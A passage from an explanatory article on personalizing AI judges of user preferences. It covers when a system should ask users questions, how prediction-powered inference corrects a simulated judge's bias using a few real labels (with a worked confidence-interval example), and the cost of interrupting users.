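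Results for this rule are promising, but the tests were artificial. In one, the system saw five of a user's past flight choices and could ask questions before predicting the next. Across this task, a guessing game and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Confidence thresholds could do about as well, but the best threshold changed with the task and the penalty for asking. The rule failed when that penalty was high. At the highest penalty in the guessing game, it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. One possible reason is that the rule relies on the model's own estimates of what it would learn, and the system asks too much when those estimates are too high.

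Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar method on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about as many preferences as a system that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. It satisfied about 6 points more with examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. In a separate question-answering test, the method asked less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction also reveals what they want. But the users were language models that reliably corrected wrong answers, and real users often leave without saying anything.

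The right question depends on why the judge is unsure. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), a proposal without experiments, suggests asking about general habits when a prediction rests mainly on what other people like, and about the current situation when the habit is already known. For the applicant, the first question might be "Do you usually prefer short letters?" and the second "Does this employer set a page limit?" If she is inconsistent, more questions won't produce a stable answer, and the system might do better to alternate between acceptable options.

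Some questions aren't worth asking, however uncertain the system is. The scoring instructions in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalize a question if the system already has the answer, could find it without asking, or doesn't need it for its next step, or if the user can't answer it. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, suggest that instead of asking a trivial question, an assistant state an assumption that the user can correct.

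### Correcting the judge's average with a few real choices

A company may care less about single verdicts than about an overall result, such as how often the applicant would prefer a new, chattier style of response. Suppose a simulated judge compares the new style with the old one on 1,000 pairs and favours the new one in 70%. Treating these verdicts as her own choices gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 73%. This narrow interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate when the bias was substantial.

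*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses a small set of real choices to measure the bias and subtract it. Let $f$ be 1 when the judge favours the new style and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the user. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has seen and $n$ that the user has labelled too, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

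Suppose the applicant labels 50 further pairs. The judge picks the new style in 68% of them and she picks it in 54%, so the judge overstates her preference for it by 14 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.54 − 0.68) = 0.56, or 56%.

**What 50 labels leave uncertain.** The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the user disagree. Say they disagree on 15 of the 50 pairs, with only the judge favouring the new style in 11 and only the user in 4. The 95% interval is then

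$$0.56 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.28}{50} + \frac{0.21}{1000}} \approx 0.56 \pm 0.15$$

or 41% to 71%. The company still can't tell whether she prefers the new style at all. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 labels, so a million more verdicts from the judge would hardly narrow it.

Her 50 choices alone would give 54% ± 14 points, a slightly narrower interval. In this example, the judge has to agree with her on roughly three quarters of pairs before its 1,000 verdicts add any precision, and few of the judges in earlier sections reached that level. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are inaccurate. The best weight here would be about 0.4, which would give a margin of ± 13 points. The weight is hard to estimate from so few labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by setting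 it more cautiously.

To get within 5 points using only a user's own choices, the system would need about 380 of them, which is too many to ask of one person. A company that wants the average over all its users could instead ask 380 people for one choice each.

**Why the labelled pairs must be a random sample.** The correction assumes that the judge is as biased on the labelled pairs as on the rest. If the applicant labels only pairs where a response annoyed her, the judge might overstate how much she likes the new style by 30 points on those pairs, and the corrected estimate would fall to 40%. The rules for abstaining and asking create the same problem because they select unusual pairs by design. A system can keep a separate random sample for measurement. It can also record how likely it was to ask about each pair and give more weight to answers on pairs it was unlikely to ask about.

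At the rates in the example, the judge would wrongly favour the new style in about 220 of the 1,000 pairs and wrongly reject it in about 80. The 14-point correction is the difference between these two errors. It adjusts the overall result but doesn't identify which 300 or so verdicts are wrong, so it can help a company decide whether to adopt the new style but can't repair preference pairs for training.

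### How often should the system ask?

Asking the user a question interrupts them, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that interruptions harm people's work more at some moments than at others and take time to recover from. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so a question about a letter can use up patience the user needs for a more important task. The 2026 paper by Dong and colleagues assigns the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The tenth question in an hour probably burdens the user more than the first and gets a less careful answer.

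Careless answers can remove most or all of the benefit of asking. Suppose the applicant picks the response she really prefers 80% of the time, which is consistent with how often people repeated their choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the judge is 70% sure, following her answer raises the chance of being right to 80%, a gain of 10 points instead of the 30 that a perfect answer would bring. If the judge is 85% sure, its verdict is still more likely to be right even when she disagrees, so asking her doesn't help.

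That argument only works if the 85% is accurate. If the judge is confident because of a false line in the profile, a system that asks only when the judge is unsure will never discover the mistake, and the judge will repeat it in every similar case. This is the strongest reason to occasionally ask at random, even about verdicts that look safe. Users can also report needs that their history doesn't contain, and PRISM participants viewed systems that ask about preferences more favourably than systems that infer them.

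On balance, the evidence favours asking each user only a few questions, mostly about profile lines that decide many verdicts. Random checks can be even rarer for each user, because a company can pool them across thousands of users to measure the judge. Asking probably takes the least effort from users when they already have a choice to make. If the applicant requests a cover letter and gets two drafts, she has to read them for her own work anyway, and sending one is a real choice that takes little extra effort.
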